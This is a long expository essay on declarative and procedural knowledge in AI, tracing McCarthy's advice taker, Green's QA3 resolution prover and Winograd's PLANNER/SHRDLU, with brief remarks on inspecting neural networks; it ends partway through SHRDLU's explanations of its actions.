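# Declarative and procedural knowledge in AI: what can be inspected, and what it costs in competence

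## Declarative knowledge, procedural knowledge and inspection

In artificial intelligence, declarative knowledge is what a system stores as statements, and procedural knowledge is what it stores as steps to carry out. Researchers have disagreed since the late 1950s about which form an intelligent machine should use. Statements are easier to read and to correct one at a time. Steps tend to run faster and can include advice on how to approach a problem. The disagreement began with hand-written programs, and a version of it has returned with neural networks, whose knowledge nobody wrote down in either form.

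A single fact is enough to show the difference. Take "all humans are fallible". In logic this becomes: for every x, if x is human, then x is fallible. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, his MIT dissertation on a program that held conversations in English, pointed out that the sentence is unambiguous as a declaration and ambiguous as an instruction. A programmer can turn it into at least two procedures:

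- When the system needs to prove that someone is fallible, try to prove that they are human.
- When someone tells the system that a person is human, record at once that the person is fallible.

Recording every consequence of a fact when it arrives is logically equivalent to proving consequences on demand, but the practical difference is large. Suppose a system holds 1,000 people and 50 general truths about humans. The first method stores 50,000 extra statements, most of which nobody will ever ask about, while the second stores none of them but repeats a deduction each time a question comes up. The logical formula doesn't specify which method to use, and Winograd thought the right choice depends on the subject. If a user mentions that someone likes poetry, it is useful to record immediately that this person is human, because many later questions will depend on it. It would be silly to record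 that they have a spleen, since countless other facts are just as important and just as rarely useful.

### Statements, steps and control

Declarative knowledge consists of statements that can be true or false regardless of how a system uses them. Procedural knowledge consists of steps, so its content includes how it is used. The judgement about poetry and spleens is an example of control knowledge, which is knowledge of what to try next, in what order, and when to give up. Such knowledge is often specific to one kind of problem. It usually takes procedural form, but a programmer can also write "try the quick test first" as a sentence and have the program consult it.

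Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, treated the choice between declarative and procedural knowledge as a spectrum. His idealised machine has a set of stored sentences, a function that revises them, and a function that uses them to choose an action. At the procedural end, both functions are specialised for the machine's job. At the declarative end, they are general-purpose, and everything specific to the job is in the sentences. He imagined a robot that paints an object green whenever its memory contains a sentence saying that the object is a box. If the memory holds only "everything blue is a box" and "G17 is blue", the robot does nothing until inference adds "G17 is a box". So even the most declarative machine needs some procedure for using its sentences.

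The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had made a related point about people. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he separated knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and denied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his best-known argument, a regress. If every intelligent act required a person to consider a proposition first, then considering it, which a person can also do well or badly, would require an earlier act of considering, and so on without end, and nobody could ever start. Ryle's opponents reply that people often use what they know without deliberately contemplating it, as when a driver brakes at a red light.

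Ryle was classifying the kinds of knowledge a person can have, whereas AI researchers were deciding how to store knowledge in a machine, and they could store the same item, such as the fact that humans are fallible, as either a statement or a procedure. An earlier edition of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the procedural/declarative distinction to AI and warns that later writers use it inconsistently, with some counting written descriptions of a process as procedural knowledge. The philosopher Jason Stanley concluded in 2011 that the AI distinction is irrelevant to whether knowing how has a content that can be true or false. A blog post, *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), disputes this because a procedure may end in a performance rather than a statement. That objection seems right for a robot stacking blocks, but it matters less for inspection,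 which depends on the form the knowledge takes and what a person can understand from it.

### McCarthy's advice taker

In Nilsson's judgement, John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), a symposium paper published in 1959, was the first serious proposal for a machine with declarative knowledge. McCarthy described an "advice taker", a program that would solve problems by deducing conclusions from sentences in a formal language. People would be able to improve it "merely by making statements to it", with little knowledge of the program or of what it already held. Earlier programs, such as the Logic Theory Machine of Newell, Simon and Shaw, also manipulated formulas, but their heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search, were part of the program code. McCarthy wanted the heuristics to be expressed in the formal language too.

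His larger aim was learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could adjust the weight it gave to various features of a position, but no scheme McCarthy knew of could have discovered an abstract principle of the game. He reasoned that a program cannot learn something unless someone could also tell it that thing, and so he began with telling. He claimed four advantages for declarative sentences:

- The machine can combine a new sentence with what it already knows.
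- Sentences have logical consequences, and the machine can have the simpler ones available without further instruction.
- The meaning of declarative sentences depends much less on their order than the meaning of instructions does, which makes afterthoughts easier.
- The effect of a sentence depends less on the previous state of the system, so the instructor needs to know less about that state.

McCarthy listed two advantages of imperative sentences. A procedure that is already laid out runs faster, and the programmer can start with a machine in a basic state without assuming that it knows anything. His remarks about order and previous state amount to a claim that declarative sentences are more modular, meaning that a person can add or change one item of knowledge with less revision of the others. Nilsson later credited McCarthy with identifying another advantage of declarative sentences,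 that a machine can use them for purposes its designer did not foresee.

In McCarthy's worked example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The premises include locations (the desk and the car are at home, and the home and the airport are in the county), a rule that being "at" a place is transitive, rules for walking and driving, and the facts that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. The advice taker would deduce from these that the man can walk from the desk to the car, that he can drive from home to the airport, and that doing both in sequence gets him there. Its last deduction is a sentence of the form "do this", here an order to walk to the car, and deducing that sentence triggers the action.

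A reader with a little logic can follow each of the sixteen premises, but the program has to select them from everything in memory. McCarthy identified the control knowledge needed for this selection as the hard part. He placed whatever intelligence the advice taker would have in the procedures that choose the premises, and none in the deduction routine, which would take too long if the program ran it on everything at once. He sketched a search that would look first for facts filed under the goal of being at the airport, then under the goal of being anywhere, then under wanting anything at all. He left the formal version for another paper and had not started programming. This paper is therefore good evidence of what proponents of the declarative programme hoped for, but it doesn't show how well a machine could solve problems that way.

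### Three tests of inspection

"A person can inspect it" may mean several things, and a system can satisfy some of them without the others. It helps to separate three tests:

- Readability: a person can say what a stored item means.
- Item checking: a person can judge whether one item is correct without studying the rest.
- Behaviour prediction: a person can tell from the stored items what the whole system will do.

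Nilsson noted that a designer who stores "every Box is Green" could just as well have written "every G011 is G023", and the machine would run identically. So even in logic, the English words show what the designer had in mind, but not whether the program uses the symbols in a way that fits those words.

An example from Winograd's dissertation shows how a system can pass readability and item checking and still fail behaviour prediction. Store four items: Turing is human; Socrates is human; Socrates is Greek; to prove that someone is fallible, prove that they are human. Anyone can read these and check each one alone. Now ask whether there is a fallible Greek, and suppose the program looks first for someone fallible and then checks whether that person is Greek. If it comes across Turing before Socrates, it proves that Turing is fallible and then fails to show that he is Greek. What happens next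 depends on machinery that none of the four items mentions:

- A program that stops at the first failure answers no.
- A program that starts again from the beginning finds Turing again, and goes on doing so forever.
- A program that returns to its most recent choice and tries another human finds Socrates and answers yes.

PLANNER, the language in which Winograd wrote his program's reasoning rules, works in the last of these ways. If the search had reached Socrates first, all three programs would have answered yes, so a person testing them on that ordering would have noticed nothing wrong. With four items, a person can easily learn how the program searches and trace the result by hand, but ten successive choices with three options each give 59,049 paths.

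Systems also differ in what they leave to inspect after they have answered. *Dimensions of Representation* (Bobrow, 1975) contrasts two ways of reaching a conclusion. In formal inference, the program builds a proof, and all the facts that support the conclusion stay available for inspection. In what Bobrow calls computational inference, a specialised procedure works out the result and leaves no intermediate steps to inspect. For example, a circuit simulator guesses at the voltages, finds the errors and tries again until the values are consistent. The user gets the voltages without a justification, and can rely only on the earlier proving or debugging of the program. A proof helps the user check one answer, but it doesn't show how the system will answer the next question.

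### Competence and its price

Competence here means solving the problems of a domain correctly within the available time and memory. These limits are essential because they distinguish competence from completeness, a logical property that is tempting to use in its place. A complete proof procedure is guaranteed to find a proof eventually whenever one exists. Some uniform proof procedures, which apply one general method of deduction in the same way to every subject, have this property. QA3, a question-answering program of the late 1960s, used such a procedure. Bobrow commented that the condition attached to completeness, "given enough time and space", is often impossible to meet. Winograd complained that programs of this kind leave out what people know about how to figure things out, and so get bogged down in searching once they have a large set of axioms.

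Adding control knowledge, which seems the obvious remedy, may make a system harder to inspect. "All humans are fallible" can be checked against facts about humans, but whether "Try rule A before rule B" is right depends on what A and B do, how long each takes, and which questions people put to the system. A person can understand the second statement at a glance and still have to study the rules around it to check it.

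Such dependencies accumulated in SIR, an early program in which Bertram Raphael had built rules about relations like part and whole directly into the code. He reported in 1964 that "each change in a subprogram may affect more of the other subprograms". Winograd, who quoted the remark, blamed the way the code was organised rather than procedures in general, and believed that a better language would let programmers write procedures independently of one another. Nilsson favoured declarative knowledge, but wrote in 1987 that nobody yet knew how far a designer could take that approach while keeping reasonable efficiency.

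### Knowledge in a trained network

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The network computes an answer by passing numbers along the connections, and training adjusts the weights little by little until the answers fit a set of examples. The resulting knowledge is distributed across many weights, and no single weight represents a fact. A network may answer correctly that Turing was fallible although none of its weights means "human", and changing one weight may alter its answers on unrelated subjects. McCarthy raised a version of this difficulty in 1958, when he argued that small, interesting changes in behaviour have no simple representation in a "nerve net". He was discussing machines that try out arbitrary behaviours, and modern training avoids the problem by changing huge numbers of weights at once. But a person still cannot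 correct one mistaken belief in a network by editing a sentence.

The tests of inspection still apply to networks, because an item need not be a sentence. It can be a unit, a pattern of activity across many units, or a circuit, meaning a part of a trained network that researchers have shown to carry out an identifiable computation. The item passes the readability test if a researcher can say what it represents or computes. It passes item checking if they can judge whether the computation is right without tracing the rest of the network. The network passes behaviour prediction if they can use what they know of its parts to forecast how it will respond to inputs they have not tried. Language models also write out accounts of their own reasoning in plain English. These accounts pass the readability test almost automatically, but their usefulness for inspection depends on their faithfulness,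 the degree to which they match the process that produced the answer.

The dispute between statements and procedures therefore leaves two questions. The first is whether rules that people can check separately can support competent problem-solving, or whether competence depends on control knowledge that ties the rules together. The second is whether the answer for handwritten rules also holds for the weights a network has learned.

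## QA3: facts in logic and one general proof method

QA3 was a question-answering program that Cordell Green wrote at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, and it came close to the advice taker McCarthy had proposed ten years earlier. A user typed facts and questions at a teletype in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about every object of some kind, or about at least one. Green's *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* explains that the program treats the stored facts as axioms and the question as a theorem, and answers by looking for a proof. QA3 searched for proofs using resolution, a rule of inference that J. A. Robinson had published in 1965, whether the subject was set membership, a river-crossing puzzle or a robot's route across a room.

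### How resolution works

Resolution proves a conclusion by assuming that it is false and deriving a contradiction. For example, it can prove that Turing is fallible from the facts that he is human and that all humans are fallible.

The program first rewrites each statement as a clause, which is a set of alternatives of which at least one must be true. "If x is human, then x is fallible" becomes "x is not human, or x is fallible". The two facts and the denial of the conclusion give three clauses:

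1. HUMAN(Turing)
2. not HUMAN(x), or FALLIBLE(x)
3. not FALLIBLE(Turing)

It then looks for a pair of clauses in which one contains a formula and the other contains its negation. Clauses 2 and 3 nearly qualify, except that one mentions x and the other mentions Turing. Unification is the matching step that deals with this. It finds a substitution for the variables that makes two formulas identical, or reports that none exists, as it would for FALLIBLE(Turing) and FALLIBLE(Socrates). Here the substitution is x = Turing, which turns clause 2 into "Turing is not human, or Turing is fallible". Clause 3 rules out the second alternative, so only the first remains:

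4. not HUMAN(Turing)

Resolving clause 4 with clause 1 leaves a clause with no alternatives, which cannot be true. Denying that Turing is fallible has led to a contradiction, so Turing is fallible. This reasoning is only safe if the original facts were consistent, and QA3 did not check new facts for consistency with the old ones.

Green's own contribution was a way to get more than a yes or no from such a proof. To find out who is fallible, the program assumes that no one is and attaches a marker to that assumption: "not FALLIBLE(y), or ANSWER(y)". The marker plays no part in the inference, but every substitution for y is also made in the marker. After the same two steps, only ANSWER(Turing) is left, and the program prints the name. The answer could also contain an "or". When Green told QA3 that either Smith or Jones was at work and asked whether anyone was, it replied yes, Smith or Jones.

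Resolution also handles the fallible Greek problem, which some search methods in the previous section had trouble with. If the program tries Turing first, it derives a clause that it could use only if Turing were Greek. That clause doesn't lead to a proof, but the earlier clauses are still in memory, and the program can resolve them with the facts about Socrates instead. With a complete strategy, it will eventually find Socrates, whatever order the user typed the facts in.

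### Plans as proofs

Facts about a changing world need something more, because a block can be on the left now and in the middle a minute later. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, handled this by adding a state to each fact. AT(A, left, s0) means that block A is on the left in state s0. An action is then a function from one state to another, and a rule describes its effect:

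- For every state s, if A is on the left in s, then A is in the middle in the state push(A, left, middle, s).

A user can then ask whether there is any state in which A is in the middle. The proof produces the answer s = push(A, left, middle, s0), so the name of the state is also the plan for reaching it. In longer plans, the actions are nested. For moving an object from b to d by way of c, QA3 returned push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s1)), which a robot would carry out from the inside outwards.

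But suppose that block B was on the right in s0. Where is it after A has moved? A person takes it for granted that B is still on the right. The program cannot, because the stored fact is about s0 and the new state is a different one. It needs another rule: if an object is at some place, and it is not the object being pushed, then it is at the same place in the resulting state. The program must apply this rule afresh for each object whose position matters and after each action. If a plan has five pushes and depends on the positions of twenty other blocks throughout, that makes 100 deductions to establish that nothing happened. McCarthy had named this difficulty the frame problem. Green acknowledged that a prover would take a long time over any problem where many such conditions mattered, though he saved some effort by letting a LISP routine decide whether two objects were the same. (LISP was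 the programming language in which he had written QA3.)

The rule about unmoved objects is easy to read, and item checking reveals that it is false. Green pointed out that a box the robot is pushing may knock into another box. He didn't try to state every way this could happen, and proposed instead that the robot push, back away, look at where things had ended up, and make a new plan if necessary. Item checking also reveals a similar gap in his axioms for a monkey that pushes a box under some bananas, since none requires the monkey to be beside the box before moving it. Green admitted that these axioms were unrealistic.

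### The cost of searching

Each resolution step is simple, but the program has to choose which clauses to resolve. Suppose a proof takes six steps and ten clauses are applicable at each, which gives 10⁶, or one million, possible sequences. If the user adds unrelated facts that bring the applicable clauses to eleven per step, the number of sequences rises to about 1.77 million. If the proof needs a seventh step instead, it rises to ten million. A program that tries 1,000 sequences a second would need about 17 minutes for one million and almost three hours for ten million.

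Real searches waste less than this, because many sequences lead to the same clause and the program can discard duplicates. QA3 had several other ways to reduce waste, which it needed because there was usually room for only a few hundred derived clauses. It kept most facts in a passive store and moved them to the active list only when they might be relevant to the question. It also worked from the denial of the conclusion, gave priority to short clauses, and deleted any clause that a more general one already covered.

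QA3's success on the Tower of Hanoi depended heavily on how a user wrote the facts. The player of this puzzle moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With one set of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc version easily. It generated 98 clauses, kept 25, and used 13 of those in the proof. But Green reported that several people had written axioms for the puzzle and that many of these axiom sets produced no solution. The four-disc version could be much harder.

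A correct axiom about moving a disc in the puzzle has to require that the stack it lands on is legal. Green noticed that a user could "cheat" by leaving out one of the legality conditions, because QA3 searched backwards from a legal final position and so would never consider an illegal one. The shorter axiom works, but it is false by itself. Someone inspecting it would have to know the search strategy to understand why it did no harm, and a later change to the strategy could break the program even if all the facts stayed the same.

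Something similar happened when Green asked QA3 to write a program for sorting lists. He found a correct proof by hand using the same rules of inference, but QA3 could not find one in a reasonable time, even though its proof method was complete. It succeeded after he reformulated the axioms.

### How many facts could it handle?

Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, judged that the systems built on this approach had handled only very small collections of facts, normally under a hundred and "often less than ten". He added that doubling the number of facts squares the running time. If that were literally true, a problem that took 1,000 steps with 20 facts would take a million with 40 and a trillion with 80. He made both claims in an introductory lecture, without giving measurements. He was also a rival whose own program stored its knowledge as procedures.

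Still, the first estimate fits the problems that Green printed in full. The monkey problem took eight axioms, the Tower of Hanoi 13, a small route-finding problem five, and a program to sort two numbers six. The largest test was probably based on SIR, Raphael's earlier question-answering program. Green reported that it took two hours at the teletype to enter the facts from SIR into QA3 as axioms and have QA3 answer essentially all of SIR's questions. He didn't count the facts, but two hours of typing is unlikely to have produced more than a couple of hundred.

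QA3 did well on these tests, answering all 23 questions in a set published by W. S. Cooper, including four that Cooper's own program had missed and 16 that another program, DEDUCOM, had missed. Its answers took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Green had taken the questions from earlier programs or made them up as tests, and he warned that they did not necessarily indicate how QA3 would perform on practical problems. So Winograd's numbers describe what people had tried with such systems and don't set a limit on what the systems could handle. But nothing in Green's results suggests that QA3 could have managed thousands of facts, and he identified searching a large store of facts as the usual difficulty in question answering.

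### Open facts and a closed strategy

If QA3 failed to find a proof, the user could rewrite the axioms, change the search strategy or tell it to keep trying. Changing the strategy was the hardest. Green conceded that even modest changes required knowledge of the program's parameters, such as the limits on proof depth and the complexity of terms. For a radical change, he wrote, the user "presently has to know the LISP language" and must modify parts of the program. Winograd quoted the passage in 1971 as evidence against the whole approach. Green's account is less damning in context, because several users had changed the strategy, and a change took about a day on average. But they still had to program, whereas McCarthy had hoped for a machine that people could improve just by telling it things.

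Some of QA3's control knowledge was not written as statements. Green's doctoral thesis, *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems* (1969), explains that QA3 treated a fact as relevant to a question if the fact was on a particular list. A user could read the fact but would find no statement that it was relevant. Green did describe the prover's strategy in first-order logic, which raised the possibility that the program might one day reason about its own methods and improve them, but such problems were far beyond what it could prove.

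On the tests from the previous section, QA3 does well on readability and fairly well on item checking, though the shortened Hanoi axiom is a warning. Its results on behaviour prediction are mixed. Green proved that any answer QA3 constructs follows from the axioms, regardless of the strategy, so a person who trusts the facts can trust the answers. The user could also print the proof, or watch each new clause appear during the search. But a person could not tell from the facts whether an answer would arrive before the program ran out of time or space, which is a large part of the behaviour of a system meant to solve problems.

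### What uniformity was good for

QA3's uniform proof procedure did remove the interdependent subprograms that had made SIR so hard to extend. Adding a subject to QA3 meant adding axioms, and a proof could combine facts from different subjects without anyone having planned for it.

Even Winograd credited the approach with modularity and generality. He agreed that a neutral notation lets a person describe a subject without knowing how the program will use the description. Green also found this useful for research, because rewriting axioms was sometimes easier than rewriting a problem-solving program. He suggested that a designer could explore a problem with axioms, write a faster special program once the solution was clear, and keep the axioms for cases where that program failed.

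Completeness had practical value too. Several earlier systems, including Green's own QA1, could not answer some simple questions whose answers followed from their stored facts in a few steps. A complete procedure can also distinguish two kinds of failure. QA3 printed "no proof found" when it reached its limits, and "insufficient information" when it had exhausted the search, which showed that the facts did not settle the question. Winograd objected that completeness could be a defect, because a complete prover given a false statement will try every way of proving it, whereas a person would see that it was hopeless and stop. His objection is strongest for large sets of facts, where exhausting the search is unrealistic anyway.

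The two men disagreed less about control knowledge than this quarrel suggests. Green was proud that QA3's search methods were relatively independent of the subject, but he expected that harder problems might require "advice" specific to them. He had already taken a first step by having QA3 call up its axioms about conditional instructions only when a proof needed them. The open question was where to put such advice. PLANNER put it inside the procedures that represented the facts, and Prolog was a later attempt to keep advice and facts separate.

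### Later theorem provers

Later general theorem provers did much more than QA3. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s, after a search of about eight days. EQP relied on a form of paramodulation, a rule for reasoning about equations that Green had also used in his sorting experiments. McCune also guided the search by discarding equations above a certain size and trying different settings. Vampire and E, two later provers for first-order logic, can try several search strategies in turn, giving each a share of the available time. Researchers have also trained models on earlier proofs to help versions of E choose the next clause.

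Better search guidance was therefore an important part of the progress, alongside faster computers and better methods for handling equality. Much of this guidance concerns the form of the clauses, such as their length, and applies to any subject, which is a point in favour of Green's original design. With the learned models, the axioms and the finished proof remain as readable as they were in QA3, but the knowledge of which clause to try next is partly stored in numbers fitted to past proofs, and a user cannot check it one statement at a time.

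## PLANNER and SHRDLU: knowledge written as programs

Users of QA3 had no good place to write down advice about how to use a fact. Meanwhile Carl Hewitt, a graduate student at MIT, was designing a language in which the advice could be part of the rule. In *PLANNER*, Hewitt (1969) made the deductive system subordinate to the control structure for efficiency. Programmers could decide how PLANNER would use each rule, and a general search handled whatever they left open. The approach got its name from the title of Hewitt (1971), *Procedural Embedding of Knowledge in Planner*.

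Hewitt (1972), in *Description and Theoretical Analysis (Using Schemata) of PLANNER*, the published version of his doctoral thesis, began by reprinting Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts two premises from a proof in Euclid but not the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be. The Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds another premise, that if all three are true then the conclusion must be, and so on without end. In his table of contents, Hewitt calls the story a fable on a declarative use of imperatives. Like Ryle's regress, it suggests that a reasoner must at some point act on a rule instead of considering another sentence. QA3 could already do this because its resolution rule was a program, but Hewitt wanted much more of a system's knowledge in that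 form. He thought a foundation for problem solving should be mainly a theory of actions and purposes, rather than a theory of truth as in mathematics.

SHRDLU, the program Winograd described in his dissertation, reasoned in Micro-Planner. Winograd, Gerald Sussman and Eugene Charniak had implemented this smaller version of PLANNER in LISP. The code below is Winograd's, slightly shortened.

### Facts, rules and goals

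A Micro-Planner program keeps simple facts, or assertions, in a data base. Its rules are small programs, which Hewitt called theorems. Here is the familiar example about Turing:

```
(THASSERT (HUMAN TURING))

(THCONSE (X) (FALLIBLE $?X)
   (THGOAL (HUMAN $?X)))
```

The top line stores the assertion that Turing is human. The rest is a consequent theorem, which gives a way to reach a goal of a certain form. Here the goal is to show that something is fallible, and the way to reach it is to show that it is human. The dollar sign and question mark identify X as a variable.

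Suppose a user wants to know whether Turing is fallible. The program sets up the goal (FALLIBLE TURING), finds no matching assertion, and then looks for a theorem whose heading matches the goal. The match gives X the value Turing and leads to a new goal, (HUMAN TURING), which is in the database, so both goals succeed. With THGOAL, a programmer can describe the result instead of calling a subroutine by name, as most programming languages require, and the language finds the theorems whose headings fit.

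If several assertions or theorems match, PLANNER picks one and records the choice so that, after a failure, it can return to that point and undo everything it has done since, as in the move from Turing to Socrates. The programmer doesn't have to write instructions for this backtracking.

An antecedent theorem takes effect when the program adds a fact. Winograd gave this example:

```
(THANTE (X Y) (LIKES $?X $?Y)
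   (THASSERT (HUMAN $?X)))
```

Whenever the program records that X likes Y, it also records that X is human. Winograd's accompanying text is about people who like poetry, but his code covers liking anything. If a user said that a dog likes bones, the program would record that the dog is human. Anyone who can read the notation can spot this mistake, partly because the rule is only two lines long. So a rule doesn't have to be a logical formula for someone to check it individually.

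### Changing the facts

PLANNER avoids much of the frame problem by changing the data base as the world changes. Winograd's theorem for putting X on Y has three steps:

```
(THGOAL (ON $?X $?Z))
(THERASE (ON $?X $?Z))
(THASSERT (ON $?X $?Y))
```

A PLANNER program for putting X on Y finds what X is standing on, erases that fact, and records that X is on Y. In the earlier example with five pushes and twenty other blocks, PLANNER needs none of QA3's 100 deductions, because no instruction changes the assertions about the other blocks.

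In return, the programmer has to keep the data base consistent. If it also records which objects are above which others, some of those records become false when a block moves, and the programmer has to write further theorems to remove them. Forgetting one of these theorems is arguably worse than forgetting one of Green's rules about unmoved objects, because the PLANNER program would go on using a false record, whereas QA3 would have been unable to prove where a block was.

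Erasing a fact leaves no record that it was once true. SHRDLU could answer questions about earlier scenes only because Winograd had it keep a separate log of every object it moved and where the object went.

### Advice about what to try

A rule in PLANNER can include advice about how to use it. Winograd illustrated this with a rule for judging a doctoral thesis, which is acceptable if it is long or contains a persuasive argument:

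```
(THCONSE (X Y) (ACCEPTABLE $?X)
   (THGOAL (THESIS $?X))
   (THOR
      (THGOAL (LONG $?X)
              (THUSE CONTENTS-CHECK COUNTPAGES))
      (THAND
         (THGOAL (CONTAINS $?X $?Y))
         (THGOAL (ARGUMENT $?Y))
         (THGOAL (PERSUASIVE $?Y)
                 (THTBF THTRUE)))))
```

THOR and THAND are like "or" and "and", except that the program tries their parts in the order given. It first checks whether the thesis is long, and THUSE makes it look at the table of contents before counting pages. If the thesis is long, the program never checks whether its arguments are persuasive. If the thesis is short, the program finds an argument in it and only then tries to show that this argument is persuasive, with THTBF THTRUE allowing it to use any theorem that fits. A uniform proof procedure given the same rule as a formula might spend a long time assessing every argument in memory,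 including those from other theses.

A recommendation list can be more elaborate:

```
((THUSE TH1 TH2) (THTBF TEST) (THUSE TH-DESPERATION))
```

This tells the program to try theorem TH1, then TH2, then any theorem that passes a test the programmer has written, and finally a last-resort theorem. SHRDLU used only the simpler options of naming particular theorems or allowing all that matched.

Such advice can greatly shorten a search. In the earlier calculation, a six-step proof with ten candidates at each step gave one million sequences. If advice reduces the candidates to two at each step, there are only 2⁶, or 64, sequences. A program that tries 1,000 sequences a second can try them all in less than a tenth of a second, instead of about 17 minutes.

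But the advice has to be good. Suppose the recommended two include the right candidate 95% of the time, independently at each step. The right candidate will be among them at all six steps only about 74% of the time. If the program tries only recommended candidates, it misses roughly a quarter of the proofs. If it keeps the other eight as a last resort, it can still find those proofs, but it may have to search most of the original million sequences. So a programmer can use advice to reorder a search without losing any proofs, but has to exclude some candidates to guarantee that the search stays small.

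### Winograd's case against uniform proof procedures

Winograd used PLANNER to make a general argument against provers like QA3. He claimed that an important part of what people know is how to figure things out, and that they have many methods for solving problems, some general and some specialised. He admitted that a computer need not work as a person does, so the claim matters only if programs without this knowledge perform badly. His evidence for this was how slow the provers of the time became as their sets of axioms grew.

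Winograd's next premise was that a neutral logical formula omits such knowledge. Written as a formula, the thesis rule states that either length or a persuasive argument is enough, but not which is quicker to check. QA3's users could guide a search indirectly by how they wrote their axioms, as the shortened Tower of Hanoi axiom shows. Winograd considered this trickery because it used a language for stating facts to give instructions.

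From this he concluded that a truly uniform prover has to "rediscover the world" whenever it answers a question, because it starts again from all its theorems even if it has just solved a similar problem. He suggested that a PLANNER program could search blindly once, save the method that worked, and try that method first the next time. SHRDLU did not do this. Later experiments that trained versions of E on earlier proofs showed that the idea doesn't require PLANNER.

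Winograd's final objection was that a complete prover keeps trying to prove a false statement, and in first-order logic that search may never end. PLANNER lets a programmer write what he called a "spoiler" theorem, which makes the program abandon a goal that the programmer believes is certain to fail. For example, a spoiler could stop a robot from trying every pyramid in the room when someone asks it to balance a block on top of one. A mistaken spoiler would prevent the robot from doing something possible.

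These premises make a good case that a problem solver needs control knowledge, but they don't establish that this knowledge belongs inside the rules. Winograd noted that designers might attach strategy programs to a conventional prover, and that QA4, a successor to QA3, would have a special language for strategy. On this point, he claimed that advice fitted naturally into PLANNER's notation. Prolog, whose debt to PLANNER was later disputed, was a later test of keeping control knowledge separate from the rules.

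Winograd expected people used to uniform procedures to call this cheating and to doubt that a program really proves anything if the programmer has given it clues. He answered that PLANNER theorems differ from ordinary subroutines because a programmer can write each one without worrying about when it will be called or what other theorems it will need. The programmer can add as much advice as seems useful, or none, in which case a theorem looks almost like a logical formula. Even with advice about the order of the steps, the program may have to search and backtrack to find a way to carry them out.

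This reasonably answers the complaint that the programmer has done all the work, but it doesn't settle whether the program's conclusions follow from its facts. Winograd conceded that PLANNER's control structure made it very difficult to characterise logical properties such as consistency and completeness. Nobody could guarantee for PLANNER programs in general what Green had guaranteed for his, because a theorem could add or erase whatever its programmer chose.

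In one of Winograd's examples, the program answers the question "What nations have never fought a war?" by going through the nations it has on record and trying to find a war in which each took part. If it finds none, it adds the nation to its list. The list will therefore include any nation whose wars are missing from its records, and any nation whose participation the program could have deduced if the advice had not made it stop searching too early. An incomplete search in QA3 might leave a question unanswered, but in PLANNER it can also produce a false answer when the question contains "not" or "never".

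### Adding a test for sturdiness

Winograd claimed that PLANNER avoided the interdependence that had hampered SIR, because programmers could call theorems by describing a goal. He imagined a system with one theorem about supporting objects and another about building houses, both of which need to establish whether something is sturdy. Each sets the goal of showing that the object is sturdy by any available means, without having to name a particular test. If someone later writes a better test, they can just add it to the data base, and the program will try it whenever either theorem sets that goal.

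This works as long as the goal allows any theorem that fits. But suppose the programmer who wrote the house-building theorem knew that two of the existing tests were fast and reliable, and recommended only those. The program would never use the new test for houses unless someone found and changed that recommendation. So the advice that makes the search efficient also makes the theorems depend on one another again.

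Winograd had mostly written SHRDLU's own rules this way. He printed simplified versions of five theorems for moving blocks, which together set 15 goals. Four of these goals only look up facts. The other 11 can call another theorem, and each lists which theorems to use; ten list only one. A programmer who invented a better way of grasping a block would therefore have had to edit the theorem that sets the goal of grasping, much as in an ordinary program.

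In lectures in 1974, Winograd said that with specific recommendations "Planner operates like any other programming language", and without them it does a general depth-first search, following one line of attempts as far as it will go before trying another. For each goal, a programmer could choose either the independence of QA3's axioms or the speed of a subroutine call. But Winograd's example of the sturdiness test demonstrates only the independence.

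New tests can also cause trouble when the program may use any theorem. For example, a program might already have the rule that a wall is sturdy if its foundation is, and someone might add the rule that a foundation is sturdy if the wall on it is. A builder might accept both as rough guides, since a sound wall or foundation is evidence that the other is sound too. But if the program has no other information about either, a depth-first search will go back and forth between them until someone stops it. Both rules are readable, and a person could approve each of them alone, but together they prevent the program from finishing a search that it could previously have ended without an answer.

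### SHRDLU's world

SHRDLU combined these theorems with a grammar of English and programs that worked out the meanings of sentences. Its user typed questions and commands about a box, blocks and pyramids on a table, and a simulated robot arm moved the objects on a screen. The program had a vocabulary of about 200 words. It took up about 80,000 words of memory on a PDP-10 computer, of which the procedures for the blocks world used about 8,800 and the assertions about the scene only about 1,300. According to Winograd, it took 5 to 20 seconds to analyse each sentence and respond.

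In the published dialogue, the user first asks SHRDLU to pick up a big red block. A green block is on top of it, so the program finds a space for the green block, moves it there, and then picks up the red one. There are three pyramids, so when the user next tells SHRDLU to grasp "the pyramid", it replies that it doesn't understand which one the user means. A little later, it reports that the box contains a blue pyramid and a blue block. When the user then asks what "the pyramid" is supported by, SHRDLU takes this to mean the blue one and answers that the box supports it.

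The program could also learn in a limited way from what the user told it. After the user defined a steeple as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, the program correctly replied that the scene contained none. When asked to build one, it moved some objects out of the way and did so. One English sentence had given it a description that it could use both to recognise a steeple and to plan how to build one. This is quite close to what McCarthy had wanted from the advice taker, although Winograd's system turned the sentences it accepted into procedures.

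SHRDLU made its whole plan before the arm moved, so it could use PLANNER's backtracking to revise earlier decisions. If it planned to put a block on the table and later found that the block would be in the way, it could go back to that decision, delete the moves that depended on it, and find another place for the block. The programmer therefore did not have to foresee every combination of obstacles.

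### Answers to "why" and "how"

SHRDLU could also explain what it had done. At one point in the dialogue, the user asks why it picked up a green pyramid, and SHRDLU answers that it did so to get the pyramid out of the way. When the user keeps asking why, SHRDLU explains that it moved the pyramid to clean off the red cube, cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green one, and put it there as part of stacking up three objects. Asked why it did that, SHRDLU replies, "Because you asked me to."

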